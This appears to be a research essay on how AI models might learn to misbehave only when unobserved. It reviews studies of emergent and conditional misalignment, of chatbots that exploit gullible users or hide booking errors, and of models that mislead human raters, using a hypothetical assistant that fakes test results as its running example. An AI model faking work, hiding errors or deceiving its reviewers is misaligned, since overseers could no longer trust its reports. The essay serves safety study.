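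In a second experiment, the models judged how strongly someone liked a sweet from that person's choices. GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that other people choose rationally. This suggests that a model can learn very well from human text what people believe about one another, which much of that text records, without learning how people behave. Liu and colleagues also suggest that editing removes many mistakes from published text before models learn from it.

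The pretrained weights may contain better information than these answers show. Psych-101 includes the same collection of gambles, and Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.53 on them, compared with 0.66 for a standard psychological model. Llama had the advantage of reading each person's earlier choices, but it also had no chance to reason its way to the "correct" answer.

An assistant that expects too much of its reviewer will usually overestimate the risk of getting caught and miss chances to fake results. But it can also underestimate that risk, because a nervous reviewer might spend an hour rerunning a test that almost never fails, which a perfectly rational reviewer would not do.

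No published study appears to have repeated the prediction experiment on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest is a working paper by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), who tested language models for a wide range of human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, including choices between gambles, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. These were the models' own answers, not predictions about people.

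### The size of the correction

The difference between Llama and Centaur gives a rough idea of how much correction an observer model might need. Fine-tuning improved the average score by 0.14, or 0.2 bits per choice. Written out in full, Centaur's adapter takes about 1.7 billion bits, compared with 10,000 for Christiano's dictionary. That is an upper limit on the length of the correction, and probably a very loose one, since the better predictions save only about 2 million bits over the whole training set.

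The learning curve gives a tighter estimate. Oh and Gobet trained a 14-billion-parameter model on one-sixteenth of Psych-101, then doubled the data four times until they used all of it. The doublings improved the score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008, in that order. The total improvement over the original model was 0.138, so the first sixteenth, some 600,000 choices, produced two-thirds of it.

To turn this into a description length, imagine sending the human choices over a slow connection with an identical copy of the untouched model at each end. Both copies train on the choices as they arrive, and the better they predict the next choice, the fewer bits it takes to send. If both ends had the finished adapter from the start, the message would be shorter. The difference is a reasonable estimate of how much information the adapter had to learn. For each stretch of training, it is at most the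 number of choices (in millions below) times how far the model lagged behind the finished one at the start of the stretch:

$$0.6(0.138) + 0.6(0.046) + 1.2(0.030) + 2.4(0.017) + 4.8(0.008) \approx 0.23$$

That is 230,000 natural units of information, or roughly 300,000 bits. The figure is crude, partly because the scores weight every task equally, regardless of how many choices it contains. It also covers many kinds of experiments, so correcting one kind of prediction, such as which tests a reviewer will rerun, could take far fewer bits.

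Even 300,000 bits would add a lot to the extra cost D, but a detection-sensitive policy doesn't need the whole correction. It can use the uncorrected observer model and get caught more often, which lowers the gain g instead of raising D. Some of the correction may also help an honest assistant, for example in explaining its work to a forgetful reader, and that part wouldn't count towards D.

### From people in general to one reviewer

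Much of Centaur's accuracy comes from seeing a person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues tested this in two experiments by having it predict each choice without the others in its prompt. Centaur then only matched the specialised models and reached about half of what the researchers estimated was predictable. With the earlier choices, it exceeded that estimate. A coding assistant usually has no such record of its reviewer in the prompt, so it would have to learn the reviewer's habits during training.

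Training an assistant also provides much less information about the reviewer than Psych-101 provides about its participants. Centaur was trained on each person's exact choices, whereas a coding assistant receives a score. A low score could mean that the reviewer noticed the fake result or just disliked the code. A model can still learn from scores what its raters miss, but probably more slowly.

Corrections learned on one set of tasks may not help much on another. When Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, although all 14 had beaten it on the familiar experiments. Knowledge of people may be even less useful if the observer is an automated grader. In a game that involved predicting other players, Centaur predicted people correctly 64 percent of the time but an artificial player only 35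 percent.

Participants in these experiments also mostly press one of a few keys, while a reviewer can open any file, ask any question or have a bad feeling about a report. Nobody in Psych-101 was responding to something Centaur had written. A faking assistant will tend to fake in the cases where it thinks detection is least likely. Those will include many of the cases where it has underestimated the reviewer, so its predictions will be less reliable there than its average accuracy suggests.

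## Bad medical advice: what it costs to make misbehaviour conditional

A detection-sensitive policy has to switch between good and bad behaviour as well as predict its reviewer. Experiments with bad medical advice provide one of the closest available measurements of how much harder such a switch makes a policy to learn. A model that learns to give harmful answers to medical questions usually becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too, probably because a policy that confines the harm to medicine is harder to learn.

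### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

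These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20 percent comes from eight selected questions, and that a broader set of 48 gave 6 percent. In most of the studies, a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish.

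The reason users ask for insecure code seems to matter as well as the code itself. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same code, but with users who requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and that model did not become broadly misaligned in the standard test. Training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports does cause broad misalignment, at rates of up to 40 percent.

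### Forcing a model to stay narrow

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why the broad result is so common. They fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. The training examples were all medical, so they fitted two policies equally well: "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine, and otherwise answer as before".

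Adding good advice on other subjects did not reliably produce the second policy. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With a smaller share of bad examples, it learned neither policy well. When the share was low enough that its general answers were all acceptable, it gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

Penalising any change outside medicine worked better. Training then minimised

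$$\text{loss}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda \times \text{KL}_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the harmful medical answers. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on advice about other subjects. The factor λ sets the strength of this penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

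Some models trained with a weaker penalty passed the general questions, but failed them once the researchers scaled up the weight change learned in training. These models had learned to be broadly harmful, but too weakly for the first test to reveal it. Models trained with the strong penalty stayed narrowly harmful even after scaling.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal state, a low-rank adapter of rank 1 (the smallest possible), and a low-rank adapter of rank 32. All three acted on the 24th of the model's 48 layers.

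They first measured efficiency, meaning how low a loss a solution reaches for a given size of weight change. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical examples each time. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

To measure stability, they replaced part of each learned change x with noise y at right angles to it:

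$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

The noise level ε ranges from 0, which leaves the change intact, to 1, which removes it entirely. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level tested, in all three forms.

When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training narrow models on the medical examples, the models became broadly misaligned. Training a broadly misaligned model with the penalty eventually made it narrow. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but that solution isn't stable without the penalty.

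In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a less misaligned solution without any penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell. No run was clearly better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested with more questions.

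It is odd that the general solution fits the *medical* examples better, since the narrow policy gives harmful answers to the same questions. The team's tentative explanation is that a narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a question as medical, and that training punishes confident mistakes severely. As an invented example, suppose a broadly harmful model gives each training answer a probability of 90 percent, a loss of 0.15 bits. A narrow model does the same, except that it misses one medical question in 50 and gives the harmful answer there a probability of only 0.1 percent, a loss of 10 bits. Its average loss is

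$$0.98(0.15) + 0.02(10) \approx 0.35 \text{ bits}$$

which is more than twice as high. But language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a narrow model could treat any doubtful case as medical. Mild doubt may matter more than outright misses, for instance over whether a sore jaw is a medical problem or a dental one. The explanation is plausible, but the team had not tested it when they proposed it.

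Another possible explanation is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the condition. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes a test of this with adapters of different ranks. The results were noisy and differed between questions, but significant misalignment remained at high ranks, so limited capacity can't be the only cause.

### From weight changes to bits

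Efficiency and stability are related to description length, though neither is a count of bits. If small weight changes are more probable than large ones in the way a bell curve with standard deviation σ describes, a change of size r adds

$$\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2}$$

bits. A change that is 20 percent larger then needs 44 percent more of them. Stability determines how precisely the description has to record each number. If a solution tolerates only half as much noise, it needs about one more bit per number. Both measures therefore suggest that the condition on medicine has a positive cost.

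Adding the single vector to a well-behaved chat model makes the model misbehave on medical questions and almost nowhere else. In this model the vector has 5,120 numbers, or about 41,000 bits at eight bits each. By the earlier argument about patches, the extra description length D of this policy is therefore at most about 41,000 bits, given the chat model's weights. That limit covers both the misbehaviour and the condition, and the shortest description may be far shorter.

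The vector is the same for every question, so it can't determine by itself which questions are medical. The rest of the network has to do that, using knowledge it already has. This is good evidence for the reply from pretrained knowledge, at least for a condition as familiar as "medical".

However, the comparison between narrow and general solutions sets misbehaving on one topic against misbehaving everywhere, so it doesn't measure D, which compares conditional misbehaviour with honesty. A well-behaved chat model needs no change to keep behaving well, so the whole narrow patch counts towards D, including the parts that a broadly harmful policy would also need. In the coding example, the reviewer would catch an assistant that fakes every test and give it low scores, which would rule out the broad policy roughly as the KL penalty did. That leaves the honest assistant and the one that fakes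 selectively.

A topic is also much easier to recognise than the absence of an observer. The wording of a question usually shows whether it is medical, but the prompt may never mention the habits that determine whether a reviewer will rerun a slow test. In the invented example, a model that misses one case in five instead of one in 50 has an average loss of about 2.1 bits. But reinforcement learning does not penalise every miss so heavily. An assistant that fails to notice an opportunity to fake a result does honest work, while one that fakes a result while the reviewer is watching gets a low score. A cautious policy can therefore miss many opportunities and still gain from faking.

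The type of training may matter too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three models towards each of 24 traits and measured what happened to the other traits. The side effects of training on example answers correlated at 0.71 between models, but at only 0.42 with the side effects of reinforcement learning towards the same traits. They ran each combination only once, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that Soligo and colleagues' result holds for reinforcement learning.

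### Characters that are conditional already

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) could explain why "harmful about everything" would be the easier policy. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Bad medical advice is then evidence about the assistant's character. The assistant could be malicious, for example, and a malicious character would also give bad advice about money. Few people in the pretraining text give dangerous medical advice but behave decently in everything else.

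Experiments on activations partly support this account. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. When the directions were added to the original model, as many as 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't separate that behaviour from broad misalignment.

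The directions came from a model that had already learned to act as an assistant, so Nadaf leaves open whether pretraining created them. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which suggests that assistant training isn't necessary for it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent.

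Characters are only a rough guide to what a model will learn. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, training a model on one trait typically changed other traits about a quarter as much as the intended one. Correlations between traits in people predicted these side effects only moderately well (0.32). For instance, training models to be cooperative made them care less about users and comply more with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology.

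The account also raises an important objection to using the medical result in the simplicity argument. Pretraining text already contains many characters who misbehave only under certain conditions, such as employees who work hard only while the manager is in the room and students who cheat as soon as the teacher leaves. A character that games its training might likewise do easy tasks properly and cheat on hard ones. If training selects whole characters, it may select one of these as easily as one that is always harmful. Giving bad advice only about medicine would then be harder to learn because it fits no familiar character, rather than because it is conditional.

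On this view, the extra cost depends mainly on how probable each character is to begin with:

$$D \approx \log_2 \frac{P(\text{honest character})}{P(\text{character that cheats when unobserved})}$$

If the honest character starts out a thousand times as probable, D is only about 10 bits. That ratio is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one. Developers train their assistants extensively to be honest, which should raise the real ratio.

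Some experience counts against the objection. Teaching a model a new personality tends to take less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when the prompt contains a password. A personality changes the model's answers everywhere, while the password rule requires the model to connect one feature of the prompt to its answers. This doesn't refute the objection, though, because a password isn't part of any familiar character either.

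A stock character would also supply only part of a policy that depends on whether misbehaviour will be detected. From the employee who slacks off when the manager leaves, a model could learn to behave differently when unobserved, but not which tests a particular reviewer reruns.

An experimenter could test this objection fairly easily by repeating the comparison of efficiency and stability with "nobody will check this answer" in place of "this question is about medicine". No published study appears to have done so.

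### Conditions inferred from what a model knows

The closest evidence on behaviour that depends on observation comes from a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe. Hua's team trained Llama Nemotron on documents in which it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to its Python code only during evaluations. The trained model added them when it was told it was being evaluated, and also when it could infer this from the situation.

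The documents stated the rule but could not list every sign of an evaluation, so the model had to rely on its own evaluation awareness. This supports the idea that training can connect existing knowledge of observers to behaviour without building a new detector. It doesn't show that ordinary training would make the connection, because the documents described it explicitly and the habit was harmless.

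A model can also infer the behaviour from its existing knowledge. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. A small part of the training data, fewer than a hundred answers, matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. These answers shared an unusual format, and the rest of the data was ordinary. After training, GPT-4.1 still identified as ChatGPT and behaved well in most contexts, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

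The biographical details were enough to select a character, and the model filled in the rest of the persona from its pretraining knowledge. However, the condition for adopting the persona was a visible pattern in the data, so the model did not have to work out when to adopt it. A model with a detection-sensitive policy would have to work out when nobody is looking.

### Conditions that remain after safety training

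Misbehaviour can also become conditional when developers try to remove emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. The last remedy is called inoculation prompting when a fixed instruction asks for the behaviour. In theory, the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, so the model does not learn that its own character is bad.

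All three remedies made models look much better on the standard questions. The researchers then changed the prompts to resemble the training data:

| Remedy for insecure-code training | Model | Misaligned on standard prompts | Misaligned on prompts resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in ordinary conversations (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
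| Requests that present the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The second remedy nearly eliminated the problem, so the conditional misbehaviour that remains is weak. The teaching requests left almost no conditional misbehaviour in GPT-4o, where misalignment reached only 0.3 percent. The result for mixed data is much more worrying, because developers' training data is always a mixture.

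The condition can be about meaning as well as format. In another experiment, the data were recipes, and the unsafe ones all involved fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea. On three such questions, between 1.4 and 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) ran a similar test with bad medical advice and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The cue was one sentence about the user's medical situation, placed before a general question.

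| Training data | General questions | General questions after a medical cue | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 34.4% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
| With ordinary good answers added | 5.6% | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| With good answers added, half of them after a sentence about the user's situation | 6.0% | 12.8% | 98.6% |

The figures are the percentages of coherent answers that were misaligned. With ordinary good answers, the model seems to learn to misbehave when the user's situation is medical, rather than when the user asks for medical advice. Mai and Kaczér argue that the situation is the simpler feature, and it predicts bad answers perfectly because none of the good answers follow a medical situation. To break this link, they copy sentences about users' situations from the training data and place them before requests that get good answers.

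The policy in the third row of the table is close to the narrow one that Soligo and colleagues could reach only with a penalty. The two studies also conflict on the effect of simply mixing in good examples. Soligo and colleagues still saw broad misalignment when five-sixths of their data was good advice, whereas here the good answers made up only a sixth of the data and cut misalignment on general questions from 34 to 6 percent. The studies used models of different sizes and different kinds of good examples. How hard it is to keep misbehaviour narrow probably depends on both the policy and which examples rule out the alternatives.

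The conditional policies that these remedies leave behind also differ from a narrow policy in scope. When the condition is met, a conditionally misaligned model is broadly harmful, even on questions unrelated to its training. This broad but conditional character may be easier to learn than one that is harmful about only one subject. It is also closer to the assistant that fakes tests, which can be thoroughly dishonest wherever it expects no check.

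A model's behaviour can become conditional even on irrelevant details. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes training runs with a fixed but unrelated instruction, such as a fact about Venus or a description of a chess player. In some runs, the model showed the learned traits less strongly once the instruction was removed. In the medical setup, one such instruction partly suppressed broad misalignment but left the bad medical advice in place. In another setup, however, irrelevant instructions made traits spread further. Each of these results came from a single run.

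Commercial models have also learned to tie behaviours to unintended conditions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a search for prompts that trigger familiar behaviours in the wrong context. Every prompt the search produced for refusals worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1 percent worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures don't show how often failures happen in normal use.

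Models may learn conditional behaviour so easily partly because it reuses existing parts of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models in which a trigger changes the language of the answer. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, the attention heads that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally represent the output language. The study covers only this kind of trigger in one family of models, so harmful behaviour may work differently.

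These conditions don't require a model of the observer. If a coding assistant gains from faking results only on slow tests, it could learn to fake those results without predicting anything about the reviewer. The behaviour would look detection-sensitive as long as the reviewer kept skipping slow tests. Once the reviewer started rerunning them, this assistant would keep faking results and get caught, whereas one that tracked the reviewer would stop.

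Most of this evidence comes from training on example answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that conditions often had less effect when a model trained on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 with an instruction to give false answers to trivia questions. Repeating the instruction then made 11.6 percent of its general answers misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the effect. They cite one result from reinforcement learning itself, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. After models had learned to cheat on their tasks, safety training removed their misalignment in conversations, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

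### How robust the findings are

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and further risky examples had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also did not find a reliable link between misalignment and a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, though earlier work had reported one.

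Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but the claim that a few good examples cure it did not hold up. Their result about the adapter's weights casts doubt on one proposed internal sign of misalignment. Nadaf's evidence is different, because blocking or adding directions changed the model's behavior. Nadaf's results on insecure code are less stable. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while fine-tuning on the same code with an educational request produced them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o, so Nadaf's result weakens the explanation that models infer a bad character from unexplained bad code.

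Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions, but Rao and colleagues did not. A difference in length is unlikely to explain the result of that comparison, because Soligo and colleagues measured both solutions on the same medical answers, and the examples they used for the penalty were structurally close copies of the medical ones. Making the misbehaviour conditional on medicine therefore probably does have a cost, although the finding comes from one model and the size of the cost could change with the data.

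The evidence for conditional misalignment is harder to dismiss as a side effect of length or format. Mai and Kaczér kept the number of examples fixed and found that extra copies of good answers had no effect unless they included a sentence about the user's situation. With ordinary good answers in the training data, a medical cue produced misaligned answers 58.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.7 percent for an everyday cue. If models are as sensitive to superficial features as Rao and colleagues' results suggest, accidental conditions are also more likely, because any feature that happens to accompany rewarded misbehaviour could become the trigger.

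## Chatbots trained on human approval

The models in the medical experiments learned from example answers. When a model learns from people's scores of its own answers instead, the raters' blind spots and weaknesses also affect what it learns. Two experiments from 2024 studied this effect, one with simulated chatbot users and the other with real raters under time limits. Later studies of real users make the first experiment's results more believable, but a re-examination of the second found serious faults in how its models were trained.

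### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. In their main setting, the chatbot played a therapist. A user described a problem, such as trying to quit smoking, and another language model rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10 as that user would. For training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The updated chatbot then talked to new users, and the cycle repeated.

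Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

The gameable users differed from the others in the instructions given to the rating model and in the background notes shown to the chatbot. Under the instructions, a gameable overspender, for example, wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, while other overspenders wanted it to tell them to stop. The chatbot never saw these instructions, but its notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. It had to learn from the ratings which kind of user rewarded bad advice.

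Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because the method explores only by random sampling. A well-behaved chatbot has to produce a slightly more indulgent reply by chance before training can strengthen it. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback.

The experiment provides fairly clear evidence that the chatbot uses information about its observer, since its behaviour changes with the observer. In one comparison, the researchers gave two descriptions of a man three days after he had stopped taking methamphetamine, changing only his character traits. The trained chatbot told the dependent version to take some to get through the week, and helped the other version look for alternatives. Ordinary benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this behaviour, as the chatbot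 trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same on them as the original model.

A gameable user, however, reads the bad advice and likes it, so the chatbot needs to predict whether the user will approve, not whether the user will notice misbehaviour. Another setting, in which the chatbot books flights and hotels, is closer to the faked test because the user can't see the error that the booking tool returns. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on without mentioning the error, or to talk the user out of the trip.

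Even here, the chatbot's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless it told them, so it didn't have to work this out for itself. The tool also failed every time, and no user could see the error. A chatbot that never admits errors would therefore score as well as one that hides only the errors its user can't see.

### Which features the chatbot used

The chatbot could certainly read the notes before this training began, so in a weak sense it used features that it already recognised. It is less clear whether it used any prior understanding that gullible people are easier to exploit. Williams and colleagues varied the clues in follow-up runs in which half the users were gameable:

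| What gave gameable users away | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notes calling them gullible or dependent | The chatbot learned to target them |
| Notes implying that their favourite colour was red, not blue | It learned faster than with "gullible" |
| No notes, but a fairly revealing message | It also learned faster |
| No notes and a message that revealed little | It struggled with one exchange but not with two |
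| Nothing at first, because the openings were identical | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

The colour result is the most informative, because nothing in human writing suggests that people who like red want encouragement to gamble. The chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making a safety-trained model more careful. If so, the model's existing knowledge about people hindered its learning. The colour result supports one half of the reply from pretrained knowledge, because training easily connected behaviour to a feature the model could already detect. But it also shows that a policy can target an observer's weakness without any real model of the observer.

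A fixed cue can't explain the last row of the table, since the chatbot had to judge from the conversation what the user wanted. Its mistakes are also reasonable given the share of users who are gameable. Suppose that bad advice gains as much with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. When half the users are gameable, any evidence that this user is one of them makes bad advice worthwhile. When only 2 percent are, the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from anyone else. The researchers also expected the error rates to depend on this share.

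Williams and colleagues did not check what the model's activations represented before training, so the experiment doesn't measure knowledge.

They did not measure the extra cost either, but their setup allows a rough limit. Anyone with the original weights, the training program, its random seeds and the users' descriptions could recreate the trained chatbot from the feedback alone. The feedback only sorts conversations into thumbs-up, thumbs-down and neither, so it takes about

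$$\tfrac{2}{16}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{14}{16}\log_2\tfrac{16}{14} \approx 0.67$$

bits per conversation. The therapy setting had 76,800 opening situations and training never reused one, which puts the total at no more than about 51,000 bits. At the usual 160 conversations for each of 24 groups of users, one round supplies about 2,600 bits, so the first few rounds supply perhaps 10,000.

This limit, like the 41,000-bit limit from the medical experiments, covers the whole of D. It favours the detection-sensitive policy because it doesn't count the bits needed to specify the users' descriptions and the training program. The true figure for a cue as simple as a favourite colour could be far lower.

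### What its reasoning showed

During training, the chatbot replied without writing out any reasoning. Afterwards, the researchers gave it a scratchpad and asked it to explain its goals before answering. With gameable users, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. It sometimes mentioned the user's weakness directly. In one case, it noted that a woman who wanted an expensive handbag was easily influenced by its opinions, and planned to use this to its advantage.

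That reads like a policy using a model of its observer, but there is good reason for caution. The scratchpad instructions were extreme, with repeated requests for the motive behind each motive, and written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained the same Llama model with a similar method in five settings. Some of the rewarded behaviours were harmless, such as preferring a smaller payment now to a larger one later. When later instructed to do the opposite, the models increasingly ignored the instructions and invented justifications in all five settings. A model can therefore produce elaborate excuses for whatever training rewarded, even when there is no vulnerable user to consider.

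### Attempts to stop it

Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. But they improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, which could make a harmful model look safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training could reward them. This often helped, but no version of it worked in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about their plans. The veto model often allowed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors.

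Selection is enough to explain the change. The veto removed outright lies from the rewarded examples, while subtler replies stayed in and earned good ratings. Training would strengthen those replies whether or not the chatbot represented anything about the veto, so the change doesn't show that the chatbot had worked out what the veto model would miss.

### Feedback from real users

The obvious weakness of this experiment is that researchers told the simulated users what to like, but real users also sometimes reward questionable replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on real conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential to weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. However, the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated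 better replies.

Companies have also trained on such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model, a network that predicts people's reactions, on the heart emojis that users attached to replies. Giving this prediction more weight in training raised heart reactions by 28 percent in a live test, but giving it too much weight produced models that kept ending their messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers had noticed that people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. A model could exploit this without any information about the person it was talking to, because replies that said goodbye collected more hearts.

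*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same problem in another production chatbot. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the reward model learned to favour flattery. The team stopped using these signals directly in reinforcement learning and kept them for ranking candidate replies. The best-known case is probably the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites as an example of extreme sycophancy. When one user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model praised the user and did not challenge the claim.

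These cases support the assumption that human approval can reward bad behaviour, so g in the odds formula can be positive. They don't reproduce the more striking result, in which a chatbot treats a small group of users differently. The evidence for that result still comes from simulated users and models from 2024.

### Raters with three minutes

The second experiment tested whether training on human approval makes a model better at getting people to accept wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model answers a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it writes a program to solve a difficult problem.

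People judged answers the models gave before and after the training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were wrong |
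|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, and calls the study a powerful real-world demonstration of how training on human preferences can go wrong.

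The raters used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness alone doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and people were fooled much less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

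None of these people took part in the training. The reading models learned from automated reward models, and the programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The human results show that behaviour learned from an automated substitute also worked on people, not that the models learned to predict those people.

### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on these experiments but came to question them. (Carroll also co-wrote the study with simulated users.) In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. Because the policy could rarely produce the right answer and the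 reward models could not identify it, training could improve little except how convincing the policy's arguments were.

With the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. The trained models gave the same letter as their answer to nearly every question. With a newer Llama model, full passages and other fixes, accuracy instead rose from 49 to 72 percent as reward increased.

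When Chandna and colleagues removed the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing passages clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but other details of the original experiment may have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. A table in their paper lists the training inputs without the passage, although they never discuss the omission in the main text. Their defence is reasonable for the judge but much less so for the model, since developers wouldn't normally ask a model about a passage it can't read.

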